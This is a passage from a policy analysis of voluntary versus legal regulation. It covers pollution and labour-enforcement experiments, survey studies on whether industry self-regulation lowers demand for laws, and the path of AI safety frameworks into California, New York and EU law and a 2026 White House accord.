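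To test this explanation, Buntaine and colleagues paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. Regulators replied to these posts about 40% more often, wrote replies that were twice as long, and were over 60% more likely to show that they had inspected the plant. Ten likes is very little attention on a national platform, so officials must have been watching closely.

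The researchers also looked for other explanations. The posts did not lead other citizens to complain more, and there was no sign that plants tampered with their monitors. Threatening to tell higher officials or newspapers made no clear difference. Plants that made consumer goods did not respond consistently more than others, so concern for their brands probably does not explain the result. The complaints appear to have led to the clean-up only through the regulator.

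If regulators had moved their inspectors from other plants to the ones in the posts, total pollution might not have fallen. To test for this, Buntaine and colleagues put 95% of plants in some cities into the complaint groups, and only 70% in others. Control plants broke limits about as often in both kinds of city, so there was no sign that regulators neglected them where complaints were more common. Separate monitoring stations found about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air of the 95% cities, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Because volunteers complained about most of the violating plants in every city, the comparison cannot show how the control plants would have behaved with no campaign.

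Buntaine and colleagues estimate that a public complaint about every violation would prevent about 51,000 violations a year. The labour would cost only about 170,000 yuan, because each complaint took a volunteer less than five minutes. The estimate assumes that officials would keep responding in the same way, but they might learn to ignore public complaints if they received many thousands of them and no protests followed.

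The volunteers had the same information as the regulator, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended for campaigners, but could not bring a case themselves. They succeeded anyway because officials feared unrest. Officials elsewhere may fear losing elections or lawsuits more than protests, so they could respond differently to a few likes.

### Who pays the auditor

From 1996, many of the dirtier factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves, as food suppliers do.

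The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying an average of 24,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

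Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator for two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants, mostly in textiles, for the reform. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random and who received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more than the least accurate. The legal limits and penalties stayed the same for all the plants.

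The engineers also checked some plants under the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors there reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, compared with about 5% under the reformed system.

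Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly about the plants that had not hired them. These firms were able to measure pollution accurately, so the false readings came mainly from the auditors' incentives.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. In one common measure, the oxygen that microbes use to break down the waste, that is a fall of about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30. But the average was 191 at plants whose wastewater was not sent elsewhere for further treatment, so a plant could cut its pollution by that much and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits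 hardly rose.

Honest audits reduced pollution only at the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit. The average effect depends partly on a few extremely high readings at control plants, and capping those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

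Duflo and colleagues could not test the parts of the reform separately. Tying auditors' pay to accuracy probably helped, because the pollution they reported rose sharply when this began at the start of the second year. The parts also seem to depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, one with a reputation for leniency would keep attracting business despite the checks.

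Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but the benefit depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution. Two years may also be too short to tell whether the reform would last, because the engineers who check the auditors could eventually start colluding with them. When they wrote, the researchers knew of no audit market where anyone but the audited company hired the auditor. Their results suggest that new audit schemes, including those now proposed for AI companies, should not rely on qualifications and rotation to keep auditors honest.

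### Foreign buyers and Bangladeshi garment factories

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. Under intense pressure from abroad, the government amended its labour law that July to require every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them.

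Western clothing companies were also under pressure. European buyers signed an agreement with trade unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which bound them to accept arbitration. Several American retailers refused to sign, partly for that reason, and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target, and their suppliers ran 600 to 700 factories. A factory that failed to take part in the Alliance's safety programmes could lose the business of all 29 companies. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in this way before it closed at the end of 2018.

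*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) tested the Alliance's programme for making the safety committees work. The trial began with 84 factories employing nearly 92,000 people. The Alliance enforced the committee law at a randomly chosen half and left the others until later. All but one of the factories that completed the trial already had a committee on paper, but about a quarter of the committees had met once or never. Committee members in the programme received two days of training and wrote a plan for carrying out their legal duties. For the next six months, they had to send the Alliance evidence that they had completed each step, and repeated failure could move the factory towards suspension.

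Boudreau found modest improvements after three to four months. Factories in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on an index of compliance with the law, mainly because their committees met more often and assessed more risks. They scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index combining safety conditions with workers' and managers' knowledge of safety. At the 62 factories with usable records, the share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15% to 16%.

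Yet the number of injuries in the factories' official registers rose slightly. Most of the extra injuries were minor, and the number probably rose because the committees made reporting easier. A researcher who had only the official figures might have concluded that the programme made the factories more dangerous. Boudreau had expected this problem and decided beforehand to judge safety mainly by what the research team could check itself.

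The programme did not noticeably affect wages or employment, and the data rule out a fall in productivity of more than about 3%. Nearly all the benefit went to factories that were already well managed. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, committees in the programme were still following the law better than committees outside it, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

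No worker died at any of these factories during the trial, so it cannot show whether safety committees prevent deaths. The trial also did not test the Alliance's building inspections, which were more directly relevant to a disaster like Rana Plaza, because they covered both groups of factories. The Alliance helped pay for the research but had no right to review or block it.

After the Alliance closed, 22 of its members joined its successor, Nirapon. But membership is voluntary, and the Accord and the Alliance together had covered only 60% to 70% of the garment industry. According to a Columbia Business School brief on Boudreau's research, in the long term the government must become able to enforce the law throughout the industry. The buyers' programmes might have made that seem less urgent, but comparing two groups of the buyers' own suppliers cannot show whether they did.

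### Added pressure where a law already exists

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | A visit from an inspector | The law and its penalties | 9% fewer injuries |
| Johnson | News of a nearby firm's fine | The law, and the inspection and fine themselves | 73% fewer violations at nearby firms |
| Buntaine and colleagues | Public complaints to the regulator | Pollution limits and published readings | 62% fewer violations |
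| Duflo and colleagues | Who chose, paid and checked the auditor | Pollution limits and penalties | 80% fewer false readings, and less pollution at the dirtiest plants |
| Boudreau | Enforcement by foreign buyers | The law and the state's weak enforcement | Small improvement in safety |

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because they measure different outcomes. Many violations never injure anyone, so a 73% fall in violations may do less good than a 9% fall in injuries. The first three results suggest that publicity is a cheap addition to enforcement when a regulator has already imposed a fine or is willing to act on a complaint. A press release or a Weibo post costs almost nothing compared with an inspection.

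It is harder to establish whether publicity and regulation reinforce each other in the strict sense. Studies like Johnson's can measure how much publicity adds to a rule's effect, but not how much publicity would achieve without the rule, which Buntaine and colleagues could not observe either. The case for reinforcement therefore depends on evidence about how the pressure worked. In China this evidence is fairly strong, because complaints that were more visible led to more inspections.

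The trial in Bangladesh comes closest to testing pressure without a regulator, since the state hardly enforced its law and the buyers' threat to stop ordering took the place of a fine. But the law still defined what a committee had to do, so the buyers did not have to invent or defend their own requirement.

None of the five studies compares an industry that has only a voluntary standard with one that has a law, so they cannot show how often a voluntary standard makes people safer than they would have been without it, or how often it does harm by preventing or delaying a stricter rule. They also deal with harms common enough to count within a few years, and an experiment with a few hundred firms could not detect a change in the risk of a reactor accident.

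Boudreau cites a study by Amengual and Distelhorst of the clothing company Gap, which audits its suppliers against its own code of conduct. The study found that failing grades improved suppliers' compliance when Gap also threatened to reduce its orders.

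## Survey experiments: whether voluntary action weakens demand for regulation

In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, firms can prevent a law by acting voluntarily, because citizens then want the law less. This is hard to test in a field experiment, since researchers cannot introduce a voluntary programme in only half a country. They can instead describe a programme to survey respondents and see whether this changes their opinion of a proposed law.

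### Six environmental proposals

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, did this with six proposals for strict laws. Five were bans on bluefin tuna sales, genetically modified foods, neonicotinoid insecticides (which may harm bees), plastic food and drink containers, and wind turbines where birds might be at risk. The sixth would have required all new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

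Each person read short arguments for and against a proposal and gave an opinion, then read about a voluntary programme and answered again. The programme was either strong or weak, and either all the companies in the industry had joined or only half had. In the strong tuna programme, for example, companies agreed not to fish in 40% of the waters where bluefin live, compared with 20% in the weak one. Finally, each person considered the same programme with participation switched from all companies to half, or the reverse.

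Some of the weak programmes required little of the companies. Carmakers promised that every car would get at least 40 miles per gallon, when existing rules already required new cars and light trucks to average 38 or 39 by 2020. Insecticide makers offered farmers free training in safe use, which product labels already had to explain.

The researchers tested the reactions of activists and officials as well as ordinary voters. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, emailed a random sample of its members, donors and email subscribers in late 2013, and 2,374 completed the survey. Another 1,722 activists had signed an online climate petition that the researchers co-sponsored. A sample of 1,708 adults, weighted to match the US population, represented the general public. In 2015, 923 government officials took part, about 9% of those invited. Three-quarters of them worked in local government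 and only about 100 in federal government, so the results are weaker evidence about Congress than about town councils.

### How far support fell

The table gives the average fall in support for the stricter law, on a scale from 0 to 100. People answered on seven-point scales, so one step equals about 17 points on this scale. Each figure is an average across the three proposals each person considered.

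| Group | All companies, strong programme | All companies, weak programme | Half the companies, strong programme | Half the companies, weak programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | 20 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Petition signers | 18 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Government officials | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The general public also became much less supportive of regulation when a whole industry acted, whether the programme was strong or weak. Malhotra and colleagues found the same in 2018, when they repeated the insecticide and tuna experiments with about 2,000 adults in each to check whether asking people for their opinion beforehand had influenced the results. They found little sign that it had.

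Maxwell and colleagues' conclusion that citizens don't lose when firms forestall a law assumes that citizens know what a voluntary step is worth. The public's indifference to a programme's strength casts doubt on that assumption. If voters react as strongly to a weak programme as to a strong one, an industry can reduce their demand for a law at little cost. Activists were harder to satisfy, but even among them a weak programme had more than half the effect of a strong one.

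Some fall in support is reasonable, because a ban on plastic containers would achieve less if companies already made them mostly from recycled material. Most of the proposals were bans, so someone who stopped supporting one might still have wanted a milder law, such as a legal minimum for recycled content. The experiments therefore show that voluntary action reduces support for strict laws, but not necessarily for milder ones.

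### Why one holdout matters

The amount of protection cannot explain why participation mattered so much. In the wind example, companies cut bird deaths on their own wind farms by 60% in the strong programme and 25% in the weak one. If companies were of similar size, total deaths would fall by about 30% if half the industry joined the strong programme, compared with 25% if every company joined the weak one. Yet across the proposals, weak programmes that covered the whole industry reduced support for a law far more than strong ones that covered half.

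A more likely explanation is that people value a law because it binds companies that would otherwise refuse to join. When half the industry refuses, the law has an obvious purpose, and it also seems unfair for the willing companies to bear a cost their competitors avoid. A law seems to add less once every company has joined.

In October 2016, Malhotra and colleagues surveyed another 608 officials and varied the share of companies taking part in finer steps. Support for a law fell by about 3 points when half the companies took part, 1 point at 55%, 5 at 75%, 8 at 95% and 13 at 100%. Adding the last 5% of companies reduced support by more than adding the previous 20%. An industry that wants to avoid a law therefore has a strong reason to bring in its last holdout. The carmakers' braking pledge of the same year came close to full participation.

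The results may somewhat exaggerate the importance of full participation, because most answers came from people who had compared it with half participation. Counting only the first programme each person read about, officials' support fell by 9 points when all companies took part and by 4 when half did. Among Audubon supporters, it fell by 17 to 19 points and 6 to 8 points respectively. A partial programme may therefore reduce demand for a law a little if nobody draws attention to the companies that stayed out. Malhotra and colleagues reported in a 2017 draft that there was an effect only when nearly all companies joined, but in the published abstract they claim only that the effect was strongest when all of them did.

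### Does criticism restore the demand?

The American surveys presented the voluntary programmes as facts and included no criticism of them. In real disputes, campaigners often accuse companies of greenwashing, or making hollow environmental claims. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested whether such accusations increase support for a law.

The experiment builds on *Voluntary Business Initiatives Can Reduce Public Pressure for Regulating Firm Behaviour Abroad*, a 2021 study by Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer. They proposed that people's demand for a law rises with what they think it would achieve and falls with what they think it would cost. Voluntary action should therefore reduce demand, because it leaves less for the law to achieve and because further improvements are more expensive once firms have made the cheap ones. An accusation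 of greenwashing should reverse both effects if it convinces people that firms have done little.

In late 2019, 2,112 Swiss adults of voting age read about either plastic packaging in shops or carbon dioxide emissions from imported cars. One group then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about the companies' voluntary efforts, such as retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by 12,000 tonnes, almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. A third read the companies' account followed by what looked like a magazine article attacking it. The article on packaging said that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones, and that shops were selling customers a clear conscience.

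People who read the attack rated the companies' measures as less effective than people who read the neutral text did, by 0.68 on a seven-point scale. They also agreed more strongly that protecting the environment was not in the companies' interest, by 0.48. But their support for a law that would drastically reduce disposable products, or petrol and diesel cars, was not measurably different. Their support for making companies report on their progress was slightly higher for cars, by 0.24, and no higher for packaging.

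Kolcava's experiment does not settle whether criticism can restore lost demand, because little was lost. With the companies' account alone, support for a law fell by 0.13 points in the packaging group and rose by 0.14 in the car group, and chance could easily explain both changes. The margins of error were about a quarter of a point, so the experiment would have detected a fall as large as the one among Audubon supporters, which would be at least 0.8 points on this scale.

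The surveys described voluntary action differently, which may explain the contrast. The Americans read that every company in an industry had acted, while the Swiss read companies' claims about themselves and were not told that every company had taken part. The Swiss also knew the subjects well. Before the experiment, 88% had put plastic waste or car emissions among the country's three most important environmental issues. Support for a law on disposable products already averaged 5.1 out of 7, so an accusation had limited room to raise it. People may have weaker opinions about what companies do abroad, the subject of the 2021 study, so news of voluntary action may influence them more.

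Kolcava found that people on the political left and those most concerned about the environment supported a law less after reading the companies' account, and that the accusation did not raise their support above that of people who had read the neutral text. On the right, where support started lower, the accusation did raise it. These patterns are only suggestive because the experiment did not vary people's politics. In the packaging group, the accusation also made people put more responsibility on shoppers, and someone who decides to stop buying packaged salads may feel less need for a law.

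Campaigners may therefore persuade people that a programme is weak without increasing support for a law. Kolcava concludes that requiring companies to disclose more is unlikely to be enough, and recommends setting targets and deadlines, with rules that take effect if companies miss them. An automatic deadline would also end the waiting in Egorov and Harstad's model.

### What people want for AI

Most surveys about artificial intelligence ask which kind of oversight people prefer. Malhotra and colleagues instead asked whether voluntary action changes what people prefer. A person may prefer a government regulator in principle but lose interest in one after hearing that every company has adopted a safety programme.

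Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran the largest experiment on preferences, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether the aim was people's safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

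Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They preferred rules developed by governments by only 3 points. Both figures somewhat understate the preferences, because the two proposals in a pair were the same on any given feature about 43% of the time. When only one of the two proposals came from government, people chose it about 53% of the time.

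This small average combines countries with different preferences. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, people in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. People also had no clear preference between governments and firms when asked about AI at work, unlike AI in policing and war. The preference for governments was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, which implies that people had almost no preference when they began. The preference for safety did not change like this, so it seems more firmly held.

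Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, does not match what Americans want. Their evidence is stronger on safety than on who should write the rules. They also did not ask respondents whether rules should be binding. A proposal developed by technology firms could be a voluntary code or could become law, as the boiler code did.

American polls with more direct questions show a much clearer preference for government. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that describes its work as independent research. Respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and by 65% to 22% they wanted government review of the most capable models to be required, not voluntary. A direct question has people consider one choice,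 whereas Lundgren and Tallberg had them weigh three at once. The institute's questions also included arguments for and against each option, and the choice of arguments can influence the answers.

In the same poll, support for a ban depended on the alternative. When the choice was between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban and 21% opposed it. When the alternative was a data centre with protections for workers and with safety, security and transparency requirements for its AI systems, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centre.

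This resembles the fall in support that Malhotra and colleagues found, but here voters gave up a ban for a milder law with mandatory safeguards, not for a company's promise. The result supports the suspicion that some people who stopped supporting the environmental bans would still have wanted another kind of regulation.

Americans are also wary of rules that AI companies propose for themselves. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 43% said such proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% said mainly to protect the public, 15% thought the motives were equally mixed, and 33% were unsure. This suspicion could make voluntary commitments less effective at reducing demand for a law. But the Swiss readers also became more suspicious of companies, and their support for a law hardly changed.

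None of these three AI surveys compared support for a law between people who were told about companies' voluntary safety measures and people who were not, so they cannot show whether such measures forestall AI regulation by satisfying the public. The environmental results suggest that the effect would depend on whether all the leading companies took part, but people may react differently to AI, whose risks are less familiar than those of plastic waste.

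### From opinions to political action

Telling a pollster that one supports a law takes much less effort than campaigning for it. If voluntary action lowers average support, the fall could come mostly from people who would never have campaigned, leaving the number of committed activists unchanged. Voluntary action could also persuade a few of the people who run campaigns to work on something else, which would matter far more than one would expect from the average.

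The results for activists are therefore more informative than those for the public, though they still measure opinions rather than actions. In a stronger test, researchers would invite activists to sign a petition or write to a legislator after reading about a voluntary programme, and count how many did.

Surveys also make people pay attention to things they would normally miss. Kolcava hid the button for the next page for 15 to 20 seconds so that people would read the texts. Few voters study a trade association's commitments, and the experiments measured opinions only minutes after people had read about them. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how much a voluntary programme changes public opinion. Officials are more likely to notice these programmes, because companies bring them to their attention. The US car safety agency used the braking pledge as a reason not to write a rule, which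 is consistent with the surveys of officials.

Large majorities in polls also do not guarantee a law. In Verasight's survey, 80% of adults wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky AI system. But when asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Politicians can more easily ignore people who agree with a proposal but do not follow the subject than a small group that keeps raising it. The experiment with complaints on Weibo showed that a few people can be enough to move an official.

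## Artificial intelligence: voluntary commitments, technical standards and their passage into law

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy on when a new AI model would be too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards. Within eight months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents, now usually called safety frameworks. No law required any of these documents. By the end of 2025, California and New York had passed laws requiring the largest developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union had also made a framework part of the easiest way to comply with its AI Act. Like the boiler code, the requirement began in industry and later became law, but its content changed as it did.

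### From company policy to law

In July 2023 seven companies made the first agreement with a government, a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to search their models for dangerous abilities by attacking them (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments did not mention frameworks. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

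At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. No later American law contains a promise this strong. But each company chose its own thresholds, nobody could penalise a company that broke its promise, and several had not published a framework when the next summit opened.

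California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of industry best practices.

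SB 53 therefore gives legal force to a company's own framework. Unlike the Seoul promise, it does not itself forbid the release of a model that exceeds a threshold. If a company's framework contains such a ban, the company must obey it or change the framework. After a significant change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The law also added duties that the voluntary commitments lacked. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or punish employees who report such risks. The largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of the dangers from models they use internally.

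Amendments removed some of the bill's strongest parts before it passed. An earlier version, as summarised by the legislation tracker LegiPlex, required yearly independent audits, but the final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal models confidential. The California State Assembly's analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two technology business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents.

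In its stated reasons for the law, the legislature described frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already established, and complained that "not all developers" were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The voluntary practice helped the law because legislators could require something that leading companies were already doing, as Congress did with toys. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

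New York's legislature approved a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

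The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, kept more of what companies had promised in Seoul. Independent experts wrote it after taking comments from companies, campaigners and academics. A company that signs must give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office, go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and have outside experts evaluate most new models. It need not publish the full framework, and must publish a summary only where that helps to reduce risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still show the AI Office by other means that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

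| Step | What companies publish | Must they hold back a dangerous model? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Reports on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | No | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A safety framework | Yes, by thresholds they set themselves | None |
| SB 53, 2025 | A framework, and a report on each new model | Only if their own framework says so | $1 million per violation |
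| RAISE Act, 2025 | Much the same as in California | Only if their own framework says so | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European code, 2025 | A summary of the framework, where needed | Yes, if they judge the risk unacceptable | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

California's $1 million limit applies to each violation, so a company could owe several million dollars. But a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Under the AI Act, it could owe $1.5 billion. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines on developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

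### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

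The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed the commitments less than six months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did best on helping people recognise AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no such models received full marks, but the eight that made them still averaged 84%.

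The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Companies also did badly on paying outsiders to find and report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing safety information with the government.

A company that scored zero may have taken steps it did not disclose. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. But every security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Some companies scored zero on model weights simply because they mostly used other companies' models.

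Wang and colleagues scored companies on their published evidence of good practice. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have had little to do with the high scores, since the Forum's members are large developers with more staff to write such documents. In the chemical industry, King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable non-members. The two results do not really conflict, because King and Lenox measured pollution rather than published evidence.

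The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. It has no scores from before July 2023, and the first seven companies to sign may already have been doing most of what they promised. The White House set up no system to check whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements require companies to report after six months what they changed because of their promises.

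Frameworks have since become common. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which about 100 experts wrote with the backing of more than 30 countries, counted 12 companies that had published or updated one in 2025. Even when a framework is public, it can be hard to decide whether the company is following it, and the company can rely on ambiguities in its own wording. The same month, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model's hacking ability as high, and the Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards for any such model. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods.

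### A European law that waited for its standards

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Besides the rules for general-purpose models, it sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. The act requires these systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but it does not specify how accurate they must be or how to test them. As with toys, harmonised standards were supposed to supply the detail.

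The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the act, and wanted them by April 2025, although the two bodies take six years on average to produce a standard. The subject was also unusual for them. Existing international standards on AI mostly helped an organisation manage risks to itself, while the act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It is much harder to agree on a test for whether hiring software treats applicants fairly than on a test for lead in a toy's paint. The standards bodies missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they shortened their own procedures to catch up.

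The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, and authorities would have had little to check them against. The act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself when standards are late. In November 2025 the Commission instead proposed postponing the duties, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

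Under the original proposal, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission declared that the standards and other guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. This would have given standards committees, in which companies are heavily represented, some control over when the duties began. The final version, in force since July 2026, sets fixed dates instead. The duties begin on December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring software, 16 months late, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as toys, a year late.

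Companies gain less from a slow standards committee when the dates are fixed. But legislators have already postponed the deadline once because the standards were late, so companies may reasonably expect another postponement. In Egorov and Harstad's model, a deadline makes a firm act only if the firm believes the deadline will hold.

The rules for general-purpose models had a similar gap, but they took effect on time, in August 2025. The code of practice came out three weeks earlier, more than two months late. It took about ten months to write, because its drafters did not need agreement from national standards bodies and could use broader terms than a technical standard requires. The comparison suggests that a law that depends on outside technical detail can take effect before that detail is ready, provided someone is responsible for writing a temporary substitute. However, the code is less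 precise than a standard, and a company can comply with it by following a framework whose risk thresholds it chose itself.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

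The accord describes four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator does the same check. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

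In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government criticised the accord's wording and found the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers, and the official argued that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a company had violated them. This reading is slightly too harsh, because extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include a promise that the companies "are committed to doing this", though it gives outsiders almost nothing to measure.

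The accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company also "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the same date.

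No date applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet the deadline just by signing a contract. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names neither a common auditor nor a method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and set the standards themselves. President Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but the meeting that set the dates was between officials and the six companies.

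The accord specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. In October the task force used sterner language, telling companies to report incidents and warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

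Other laws could still apply to a company that secretly broke its commitments. SB 53 prohibits false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion article critical of the large developers, reports that the FTC revealed on September 30 that it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others had disclosed and contained incidents with their AI agents. But a company would not deceive anyone by announcing that it was leaving the accord.

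The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later, and several bills before Congress would go further. The accord could forestall those bills if the public and legislators conclude that the companies have already dealt with the problem. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest this is less likely while large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon stay out of it.

### Who checks the companies

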